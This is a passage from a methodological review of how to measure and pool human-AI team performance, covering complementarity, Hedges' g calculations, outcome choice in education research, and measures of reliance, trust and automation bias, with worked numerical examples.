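A team that fails to beat the AI may have wasted the human's knowledge, or the human may have had little to add. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which cases the human and the AI each got right. The following breakdown of 100 decisions about whether a review is fake is invented, but it matches the actual scores. It assumes that the human's errors are independent of the AI's.

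| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Team is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Only the AI | 33 | 27 |
| Only the human | 15 | 2 |
| Neither | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 69 |

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses this kind of breakdown to derive exact conditions for synergy. Suppose the team always keeps an answer that the human and the AI agree on. The team then beats the AI only if people correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice. In the table they correct 2 and introduce 6, so the team scores 4 points lower than the AI. The team beats the human only if people accept more useful corrections than harmful ones. Here they accept 27 useful and 13 harmful corrections, so the team scores 14 points higher than the human.

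At least one partner is right in 88 of the 100 cases, so 88 is the ceiling for a team that always picks the right partner, compared with 73 for the AI alone. If a coin replaced the human, the ceiling would still be about 87, although nobody could tell when to trust the coin. In tasks with two possible answers, a high ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the human has something to contribute.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, separate what a team could gain from what it does gain. In their illustration, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and a human gets 15 wrong. The complementarity potential is the AI's 13 errors. The team could correct 8 of them by choosing the human's answer, but the other 5 would require an answer that neither partner had given. The team makes 9 errors, so it achieves a complementarity effect of 4 cases, or 31% of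 the potential. It corrects 3 of the 8 errors and 3 of the 5, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right.

Hemmer and colleagues applied these measures in two experiments. In one, 101 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final figure. Some also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. The average error was $163,080 for the AI alone, $160,095 for teams without photographs and $148,009 for teams with them. The teams without photographs were not significantly better than the AI. Photographs increased the gain available from choosing the better estimate in each case, and participants who saw them also achieved a larger share of that gain (45%, compared with 34% for those who did not).

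In the other experiment, 144 people classified images with one of two AI models. Both models were wrong on 27% of the images, but Hemmer and colleagues had trained one to complement people by doing well on images that people find difficult. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time in both groups. Teams had an error rate of 25% with the ordinary model and 15% with the complementary one. The usual baselines were practically identical, so a meta-analysis that recorded only average scores could not explain the difference between these teams.

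Most syntheses have only average scores. Vaccaro and colleagues extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes, which do not show whether the human and the AI failed on the same cases. Researchers can find this out by asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as Hemmer and colleagues did. Few of the papers that Lai and colleagues surveyed used this method. One drawback is that people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it.

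## Putting different performance measures on one scale

Analysts compute Hedges' g from the mean, standard deviation and number of participants in each condition. The result depends on how researchers designed the experiment as well as on how much the AI helped.

### Calculating Hedges' g

Suppose 50 people check reviews alone and score 62% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Another 50 people check them with an AI and score 68%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Analysts first pool the two standard deviations, where n is the size of each group:

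s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)] = √[(49 × 121 + 49 × 81) / 98] = 10.05

The difference divided by s is d = 6 / 10.05 = 0.597. In small samples d is slightly too large on average, so analysts multiply it by a correction factor:

J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1) = 0.992

This gives g = 0.59. The correction hardly matters here, but with ten people in each group it would lower the result by 4%. The variance of g is

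J² × [(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))] = 0.985 × (0.0400 + 0.0018) = 0.041

The first term in the brackets reflects uncertainty about the two means, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.99.

In many experiments the same people work both alone and with the AI. Suppose 50 people do both, with the same means and standard deviations as before, and their two scores have a correlation r of 0.6. The effect is still 0.59, but the variance becomes

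J² × 2(1 − r) × (1/n + d² / (2n)) = 0.969 × 0.8 × (0.0200 + 0.0036) = 0.018

J is a little smaller because its formula now uses n − 1 = 49 instead of n₁ + n₂ − 2. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between them, so the standard error falls to 0.14 even though the experiment needed half as many people. If a paper doesn't report r, analysts must calculate it from the raw data or take it from a similar study. If r were 0.2, the standard error would be 0.19.

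Some papers instead divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the individual changes. In the example, that standard deviation is 9.1 points, which gives an effect size of 0.66. If r were 0.8, the standard deviation would be 6.6 points and the effect size would be 0.91, even though the means and the spread of scores would be the same. Analysts can't average these effect sizes with those from separate groups without converting them.

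In the 2024 synthesis, 198 of the 370 effect sizes come from experiments in which the same people worked under both conditions. Their average augmentation is 0.74, compared with 0.52 for experiments with separate groups, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The difference could be due to practice, if people usually worked alone first, or to the choice of divisor in g. The supplement doesn't give a formula for g, so readers would need the analysis code to check the second explanation.

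### Why more cases give a larger effect

The standard deviation in the formula measures how much participants' observed scores vary. Some of that variation comes from differences in skill. The rest comes from chance, which adds more variation when each person judges fewer cases.

Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an AI raises everyone's accuracy by 5 points. How large is g if each person judges M cases?

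1. Someone whose true accuracy is p percent will not score exactly p on a test of M cases. If each case is an independent draw, the variance of the score around p is p(100 − p)/M, in squared percentage points.
2. The average of p(100 − p) across people is 100 × 70 minus the average of p². The average of p² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 4,900 + 25 = 4,925. The result is 7,000 − 4,925 = 2,075.
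3. The variance of observed scores is therefore 25 + 2,075/M, where 25 comes from real differences between people and the rest from luck.
4. With 15 cases this is 25 + 138 = 163, so the standard deviation is 12.8 points and g is 5/12.8 = 0.39. With 500 cases it is 25 + 4 = 29, so the standard deviation is 5.4 points and g is 5/5.4 = 0.93.

| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores (points) | g for a gain of 5 points |
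|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.8 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.00 |

These figures use the spread of unaided scores as the divisor and omit the small-sample correction. If all participants judge the same cases and some cases are much harder than others, chance contributes less to that spread, so g depends less on the number of cases.

Some experiments have used 15 cases and others 500. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) recoded the studies in the 2024 synthesis and found a median of 30 main-task trials per study. Most studies reported only average performance over all trials, so if people learn during the session when to trust the AI, more trials may raise the gain itself as well as g.

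To convert the average augmentation of 0.64 back into accuracy, a reader needs to know the spread of scores. In the example, 0.64 would be 8.2 percentage points if each person judged 15 cases and 3.5 percentage points if each judged 500.

The usual weights don't correct for this. With 50 people in each group, the variance of g is about 0.041 for the 15-case experiment and 0.044 for the 500-case one, so the 500-case experiment gets slightly less weight even though it measured people more precisely. If analysts pooled percentage points instead, the 500-case experiment would get 5.6 times as much weight as the 15-case one, because its estimate of the gain is much more precise. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their model weights results by variation across participants and doesn't account for differences in measurement error.

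Analysts can try to remove the luck. If they know the mean score, the observed variance and M, they can estimate the variance of true accuracy:

true variance = (M × observed variance − mean × (100 − mean)) / (M − 1)

For the 15-case experiment this gives (15 × 163.3 − 70 × 30) / 14 = 25, the correct value. But with two groups of 50, sampling error in the observed variance is about 14% of 163, or 23, which is almost as large as the 25 the analyst wants to recover. The correction works better for experiments with many cases, but those experiments need it less. For experiments with few cases, reporting the gain in percentage points alongside g is safer.

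The unit of analysis can matter even more. Some papers pool all decisions and report one accuracy figure for each condition. If an analyst treats every decision as a separate observation, each one scores either 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is about 46 points and the same 5-point gain gives a g of 0.11. The 2024 synthesis uses the individual participant as its unit.

### Differences in the people tested

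The spread also depends on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose an AI adds 5 points to the accuracy of both radiologists from one hospital, whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and crowdworkers, whose scores have a standard deviation of 12. The standardized effects are 1.25 and 0.42. An analyst running a meta-regression could then conclude that experts benefit three times as much from AI, although both groups gained the same number of correct answers per hundred cases. Recruiting trainees alongside the radiologists would widen the spread and lower that group's g.

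An AI can also change the spread of scores. If it mainly helps the weakest participants, the assisted group's scores will be closer together. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 points without the AI and 6 with it, and the mean gain is 6 points. Dividing the gain by the pooled standard deviation of 9.5 gives 0.63, while using the unaided group's gives 0.50 and the assisted group's gives 1.00. The unaided group's standard deviation is the better choice for comparing several AI systems on one task, because the systems cannot affect it.

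### An AI with only one score

Measuring human-AI synergy often requires a comparison with the AI alone, but it is unclear what standard deviation to use for the AI. A model that gives the same answers for every participant has one score and no variation across participants.

The supplement to the 2024 synthesis gives one formula for the standard deviation of human, AI and team performance, based on how far each participant's average score is from the overall mean. This makes sense for the AI if participants saw different cases, because its accuracy would then vary between participants. If everyone saw the same cases, the formula gives the AI a standard deviation of zero, and the supplement's description of data collection gives no alternative.

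The fake-review experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. The AI scored 73% for every participant, while the team scored 69%. Suppose the standard deviation of the team's scores was 10 points (an invented figure) and an analyst gives the AI the same nominal sample size as the team.

- Pooling 10 with zero gives a standard deviation of 7.1 and an effect of −0.57.
- Using only the team's standard deviation gives −0.40.
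- Using the AI's variation from case to case, which is about 44 points, gives −0.09.

The choice of divisor can't turn a loss into a gain in a single experiment, but here it changes the size of the loss sixfold. The AI was the better partner for 249 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 synthesis, so the rule for the AI's standard deviation could considerably affect the average synergy.

A sensible rule is to divide both augmentation and synergy by the standard deviation of people working alone, so that the two effects are in the same units and can be compared. The variance calculation should treat the AI's score as a fixed number, because this comparison has only one sample of people. With 25 participants and an effect of −0.40, the standard error is then about 0.21. Wrongly treating the AI's score as the mean of a second sample of 25 would give 0.28.

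### Speed, rated quality and reversed scales

A standardised gain in speed counts as much in an average as an equal gain in accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn in AutoAnalysis that the two are not equivalent for practical decisions. This is a particular problem when one experiment measures several outcomes. If an AI makes people faster by 1.0 standard deviations and less accurate by 0.4, the average effect is 0.3, which seems like a modest improvement but hides a loss of accuracy that a hospital might not accept in exchange for speed. Analysts can avoid this by pooling each kind of outcome separately.

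Researchers can also measure the time people take to produce work of acceptable quality. The first version of the 2024 synthesis included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and the measure was speed among submissions more than 80% correct. In Nature Human Behaviour's published review file, a referee called this threshold somewhat arbitrary and asked how many participants had failed to reach it. That number matters because if the weakest participants fail more often in one condition, dropping them makes that condition look faster.

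When performance is measured by ratings, g also depends on how many raters are averaged. In one experiment in the 2024 synthesis, summaries that people wrote alone scored 5.8 out of 7, and summaries that an AI drafted and people edited scored 5.5. Whether a difference of 0.3 is large depends on how much the ratings vary, and some of that variation comes from disagreement among raters. Averaging over more raters reduces that part of the variation and so increases g, just as adding cases does.

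For time and errors, lower numbers are better, so analysts have to reverse the sign of the effect. If ten studies each have a true effect of 0.5 and the analyst forgets to reverse one of them, the average falls to 0.4.

For synergy, analysts also have to check whether higher or lower values are better before they choose the better partner as the baseline. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* lists a kitchen game in which the human needed 37.82 steps, the AI 34 and the team 38.37. Fewer steps are better, so the AI is the baseline and the ratio is 34/38.37 = 0.89, which is a loss. Dividing the team's figure by the higher of the other two would give 1.01 and wrongly suggest a slight gain.

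### Alternatives to Hedges' g

Analysts can avoid dividing by the spread between people if the studies measure similar things. The table shows several alternatives applied to two gains of 5 points.

| Measure | From 70% to 75% | From 94% to 99% | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 5 | 5 | Studies use the same outcome on similar cases |
| Log odds ratio | 0.25 | 1.84 | Answers are right or wrong, and studies differ in difficulty |
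| Ratio of correct answers | 1.07 | 1.05 | Seldom, because the ratio of errors tells a different story |
| Ratio of errors | 0.83 | 0.17 | The reader cares about the share of errors that the AI removes |
| Ratio of mean times or costs | Does not apply | Does not apply | The scale has a true zero |
| Area under the ROC curve | Needs graded ratings | Needs graded ratings | People rate how likely each case is to be positive |
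| Expected cost | Needs each type of error | Needs each type of error | Analysts can defend the costs and the mix of cases |

A hospital can use a percentage-point difference directly, but the last few points before 100% are usually the hardest to gain. The first change in the table removes one in six errors, while the second removes five in six.

The log odds ratio reflects this difference. Odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, so they rise from 2.3 to 3.0 in the first change and from 15.7 to 99 in the second. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* compares many results as ratios of means and as ratios of odds, using the better partner as the baseline. Teams that looked for deepfakes (fabricated videos) scored 73% against a baseline of 66%, and teams that classified endoscopic images detected 96% of positive cases against a baseline of 93%. The deepfake result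 is better as a ratio of means (1.11 against 1.03) but worse as a ratio of odds (1.39 against 1.75).

Odds become unstable close to 100%. Two results for spotting objects in images both appear in that manuscript as 97% against a baseline of 98%, yet their odds ratios are 0.70 and 0.78 because the unrounded figures differ. At exactly 100%, the odds are infinite. According to the manuscript, small changes near a limit may also have no practical value, such as cutting the cost of a customised report from one cent to a tenth of a cent.

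Analysts who use odds must account for each person making many decisions. In the earlier example with 500 cases, 50 people make 25,000 decisions. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of 0.29 points for the group's accuracy, when the true figure is 0.76. A standard formula converts odds ratios to the scale of g by multiplying the log odds ratio by 0.55. This turns the change from 70% to 75% into an effect of 0.14, while the participants' average scores give 0.39 or 0.93 for the same change. An analyst who mixes the two methods could mistake the difference in calculation for a difference between studies.

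For times and costs, a ratio of means is often the clearest choice. If people finish in 20 minutes with an AI and 30 without it, the ratio is 0.67, however much their individual speeds vary. Analysts pool the logarithm of the ratio so that halving and doubling the time count as equally large changes. They still need standard deviations to weight the studies, and most of the studies in the manuscript did not report enough data for this. The manuscript therefore gives a plain mean and median. It also expresses doubt that a weighted average across such different tasks would mean much, comparing it to the average weight of all animals on earth.

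### When the mix of cases matters

All the accuracy measures above depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers include. Suppose an AI raises the share of cancers that a doctor detects from 80% to 90%, but lowers the share of healthy patients whom the doctor correctly clears from 90% to 85%. In an experiment where half the scans show cancer, accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have cancer, the same changes lower accuracy from 89.9% to 85.1%.

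The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. It is the probability that a doctor rates a randomly chosen cancer scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how common cancer is or on how suspicious a scan has to look before the doctor acts. Researchers can only calculate it well if participants give graded ratings, but many experiments collect only a yes or no. Analysts also need to distinguish it from accuracy. In one study listed in the manuscript, the AI was right about 69% of statements but had an area under the curve of 0.75.

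A hospital can use expected cost to judge whether extra detections are worth the extra false alarms, which it can't do from the area under the curve alone. In the example, 10 of 1,000 screened patients have cancer. The doctor alone misses 2 of them and sends 99 healthy patients for further tests, while the doctor with the AI misses 1 and sends about 149. The AI prevents one missed cancer but adds about 50 false alarms, so it reduces the expected cost only if a missed cancer is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. People will disagree about the true ratio, so publishing this break-even point is more useful than publishing a single total. Analysts can't calculate it from an overall accuracy score, because they need the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms separately.

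### What counts as performance in education

A good statistic doesn't help if the outcome is a poor measure of what readers care about. Research on AI in education is a clear example, because its syntheses report very large effects. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, a meta-analysis of generative AI in education, cites an earlier synthesis of 29 studies with an average g of 0.92 and another, by Tlili and colleagues, with an average of 1.10 across 85 studies.

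The commentary *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* (2025) argues that the choice of outcome measures severely limits what such averages show. It codes the outcomes in the studies behind two large meta-analyses, one on chatbots and one on learning with ChatGPT. Only 12% of the studies used standardised achievement tests, and 10% measured real-life outcomes such as course grades.

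Tests that researchers write themselves often cover a narrow skill and may follow the teaching too closely. If a chatbot drills students on 20 French words and they are then tested on those 20 words, the gain could be 1.0 standard deviations, while a general French test might show a gain of 0.1. Both measurements would be correct, but a school that wants students to learn French needs the result from the general test.

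The commentary also raises a problem specific to AI. Some tests measure the student and the AI together. A student who writes a better essay with ChatGPT has shown human augmentation, but may have learned nothing. To measure learning, researchers have to test the student later without the AI. In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills.

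The commentary recommends that analysts compare effects by type of outcome and give priority to outcomes further from the lesson, such as grades or standardised tests. The first recommendation is easy to follow if analysts record the type of test for every effect size. The second depends on primary researchers, because few existing studies measured such outcomes.

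## Combining measures of reliance and trust

Performance scores measure how well a human-AI team did, but not how people used the AI's advice. Researchers therefore also measure reliance, which is how far a person's final decision follows the advice, and trust, which is the person's attitude to the AI. Reliance and trust can differ, as when a doctor trusts a system in general but overrules it on a particular scan.

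*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which usually means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance, eight measured underreliance, and about ten used two newer measures called RAIR and RSR. Twenty also collected ratings, such as trust or confidence. These results are hard to combine, partly because researchers use the same name for different calculations.

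### The main measures

Most measures of reliance require two answers from each person, one before seeing the advice and one after.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from it | Whether the switches were improvements |
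| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice | Whether the advice was accurate |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | How people respond to wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | How people respond to correct advice |
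| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ a total that varies between studies | How often people reject correct advice |
| Underreliance | Correct advice rejected ÷ a total that varies between studies | How often people follow wrong advice |
| Questionnaire trust | Average rating of statements about the AI | What people do with the advice |

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. Suppose someone values a house at $200,000, the AI estimates $240,000, and the person settles on $210,000. The weight is $10,000/$40,000 = 0.25. A final value of $190,000 would also give 0.25, because the formula ignores direction. In a yes-or-no task the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch fraction.

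RAIR and RSR only make sense together, because someone who never switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RSR of 1 but a RAIR of 0, and someone who always switches has the reverse. Both measures also leave out some cases when there are more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue, so they could drop one wrong diagnosis for another that the AI recommended, which neither measure counts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defines RSR more broadly, giving credit for rejecting wrong advice even if the person's own answer was wrong.

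"Overreliance" is the least consistently defined term. Under the oldest definition that Raees and Papangelis describe, it includes keeping a wrong first answer when the AI gives the same wrong answer. RAIR and RSR exclude this case. A third approach, used to study how far technology dominates decisions, calls switching from a wrong answer to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance", while RAIR counts the same switch as a success.

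Printed formulas also need checking. Raees and Papangelis invert the formula for weight of advice, which would turn a value of 0.25 into 4. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) labels the formula for RSR as RAIR.

### Why agreement rates cannot be pooled

Agreement depends on how accurate the AI is, even if people respond to its advice in the same way. Suppose people choosing between two options are right 70% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Their RAIR is 0.6 and their RSR is 0.7. The table shows the results of 1,000 decisions with a 90%-accurate AI and 1,000 with a 60%-accurate one.

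| First answer | Advice | Cases, 90% AI | Final answer matches AI | Cases, 60% AI | Final answer matches AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 | 630 | 420 | 420 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 270 | 162 | 180 | 108 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 21 | 280 | 84 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 843 | 1,000 | 732 |

The number of cases in each row comes from multiplying the two accuracies, so the first row is 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 630. With only two options, a person and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer, so the person keeps it. People switch to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right (270 × 0.6 = 162) and in 30% of the cases where only the person is right (70 × 0.3 = 21).

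Agreement is therefore 84% with the better AI and 73% with the worse one. For these people, agreement equals 51% plus 0.37 times the AI's accuracy. In a meta-regression across such experiments, people would appear to rely more on better systems, even though their response to advice had not changed. Agreement also depends on people's own skill. If they were right 90% of the time alone, with the same RAIR and RSR, they would agree with the 90%-accurate AI in 90% of cases instead of 84%.

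*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because initial agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. The other measures for the same decisions show that this restriction alone does not make studies comparable.

| Measure | 90% AI | 60% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 54% | 42% |
| RAIR | 60% | 60% |
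| RSR | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong final answers that match the AI's, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right answers abandoned for wrong advice, as a share of initial disagreements | 6% | 18% |

The switch fraction falls because the worse AI is wrong in more of the disagreements, and these people resist wrong advice more often than correct advice. Researchers have used both of the last two rows as measures of overreliance. Overreliance is 51% for both systems by one measure, but appears to triple by the other.

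Data from clinicians also show that agreement with an AI reveals little about its influence on their decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical experiments. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but its influence varied widely. When clinicians reading MRI scans were wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they kept their answer several times as often as they corrected it.

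RAIR and RSR are better suited to pooling, but they can be based on very few cases. If each person in the example judged 30 cases with the 90%-accurate AI, they would see only about two in which their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. About 11% of participants would see none, so they would have no RSR. Analysts should pool the counts with a model that allows for differences between people, instead of averaging each person's ratio.

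### Syntheses of aversion and trust

Most large syntheses in this area concern attitudes more than reliance. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, compares how people respond to AI and to humans in the same role. It covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). Readers can interpret these d values as they would Hedges' g.

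*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* combines outcomes that range from whether job applicants consider an algorithm fair to whether people follow a computer's forecast. The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so the average depends on the mix of the two. The broad pattern still holds as a description of preferences, since it remained when the researchers removed eight outliers or excluded the lower-quality studies, according to the supplement. But individual results vary a great deal. Without the outliers, the 80% prediction interval for the contexts that favour AI runs from −0.14 to 0.67. The true effect of a new study should fall within this range four times in five, so some new studies in those contexts would find a mild preference for humans.

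The synthesis cannot show whether people were right to prefer AI or humans, because its ratings of AI capability do not measure how accurate the AI was. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, a group of coders rated how capable they perceived AI to be in each context.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found that consumers were, on average, slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). The effects include 161 measures of feelings, 131 of behaviour and 121 of beliefs. Aversion was weaker in newer and more realistic studies, and Zehnle and colleagues conclude that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it. That conclusion could hold despite the mix of outcomes, provided that the realistic studies measured a similar mix to the rest. The average is a poor guide to current attitudes because it covers two decades.

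Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it, across 90 studies. They report this for trust as a whole, although researchers measure trust both by questionnaire and by behaviour. The finding supports a claim about trust in general, but it does not establish that explanations help people reject bad advice or perform better. *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 302 effects from 30 studies with 109,758 participants, examines which perceived risks are associated with distrust of AI services. It combines risks as different as errors, invasion of privacy and social disruption. Its results can show what worries consumers, but their distrust does not need correcting if the service does make many errors.

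### Pooled estimates of reliance and automation bias

The most useful pooled figures on reliance come from a reanalysis of ten existing datasets, not from a systematic review. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it in 34% of cases (a RAIR of 0.34). When the advice was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer in 80% of cases (an RSR of 0.80).

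Looking only at the 80%, one might conclude that people are good at spotting the AI's errors. In fact they rarely changed their minds at all. Berger and colleagues separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which distinguishes the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) from a general tendency to accept or reject it (c). Both come from z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

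d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −[z(0.34) + z(0.20)] / 2 = 0.63

The 0.20 is the share of wrong advice that people followed. A d′ of zero would mean people could not tell good advice from bad, so 0.43 is weak, and the positive c means they tended to reject advice. People with the same d′ but no such tendency would have a RAIR and an RSR of about 0.58 each. Pooling RSR alone would make the cautious group look much better at handling wrong advice.

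People tended to stick with their first answer in all ten datasets, which makes this finding more credible than the exact percentages. The strength of this tendency and people's ability to judge advice differed considerably between datasets. Only five of the studies had the same people judge the same cases with and without advice, so changes of mind could not be observed directly in the others.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and discount contrary information, is harder to pool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Researchers also measure it in different ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, uses one measure of reliance as a proxy for both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion one has already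 seen.

Other studies compare people's accuracy when the advice is correct with their accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The suggestions only appeared to come from an AI. The researchers made the first 10 correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The results show that strong automation bias is possible, but a hospital could not use them to predict how often it would happen with a real system.

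*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and describes this gap as characteristic of automation bias. A gap of that size can also arise without any influence from the AI, if the cases it gets wrong are hard for people too. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between a first person and the AI. The second person would be right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 24 points.

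Comparing people's answers before and after advice avoids this problem. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports a radiography experiment in which accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). An analyst could pool changes like these across similar tasks, but should not average them with the gaps from the mammography and autism experiments.

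### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

More trust or reliance is an improvement only if the AI is right often enough when people switch to its answer. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the 90%-accurate AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements, so people would become more accurate even if they switched to its answer in a random selection of them. The 60%-accurate AI is right in only 180 of 460, so switching at random would make people less accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which made them less susceptible to bias but may also lead them to ignore accurate advice.

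*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. It defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the more likely one. The appropriate level of reliance is the probability that this decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two answers differ.

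In an invented example of the method, a person and an AI make the same 100 two-option decisions. They agree on 60 and are right in 50 of those. In 20 of the 40 disagreements, the AI is confident and has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 20, it is unsure and has a 40% chance, so the person has a 60% chance.

| Way of deciding | Disagreements in which the person follows the AI | Expected correct answers |
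|---|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 0% | 64 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 76 |
| Ideal: follow the AI only when it is confident | 50% | 80 |
| Best possible when following the AI 75% of the time | 75% | 78 |
| Actual person, who ignores the AI's confidence | 75% | 73 |

The actual person follows the AI in 15 disagreements of each kind. This gives 14 correct answers when the AI is confident and 9 when it is unsure, for a total of 73. The person relies on the AI too much, since the ideal level of reliance is 50%, although one might conclude the opposite because always following the AI would give 76. The excess reliance loses 2 points (80 − 78), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 5 points (78 − 73) are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling this person to trust the AI less would do little good without helping them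 notice when it is unsure.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 4 points, the amount that ideal use of both answers adds to the better partner's score (80 − 76). This puts different tasks on one scale, but the results become unstable when the divisor is close to zero. They reanalysed one experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human answers. A synthesis should therefore also report the losses in points.

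The method changed the interpretation of another experiment, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that reliance was above the ideal level, but found that this reduced performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from people choosing poorly which recommendations to accept.

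Campagner and colleagues object that this definition of reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. The level of reliance alone does leave it out, but discrimination loss captures it. In practice, it is also hard to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could know. If every case is a unique text, a model fitted to the results can memorise the right answer to each one, which sets a standard no one could meet. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and testing the result on held-out data.

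### Data that a study needs to report

For two-option tasks, analysts can calculate all the measures of reliance above from eight counts, one for each combination of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Published averages seldom allow them to recover all eight. A study whose reliance results others can combine would report:

- The eight counts for each participant. With more than two options, it should also report whether the first and final answers matched the AI's.
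- For numerical tasks, the first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the correct value in every case.
- The AI's accuracy on the cases in the experiment, and what the researchers told participants about it.
- Whether each person answered before seeing the advice, or a separate group provided the unaided answers.
- The formula for each measure of reliance, and the wording and scale of each trust question.
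- The reward or cost attached to each kind of answer, which the decision-theoretic method requires.

The simplest way to provide most of this is a data file with one row per decision and labels for the participant and the case. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which 200 people judge 20 cases each. The data file would have 4,000 rows, each with the case, the true outcome, the first answer, the AI's recommendation and explanation, and the final decision.

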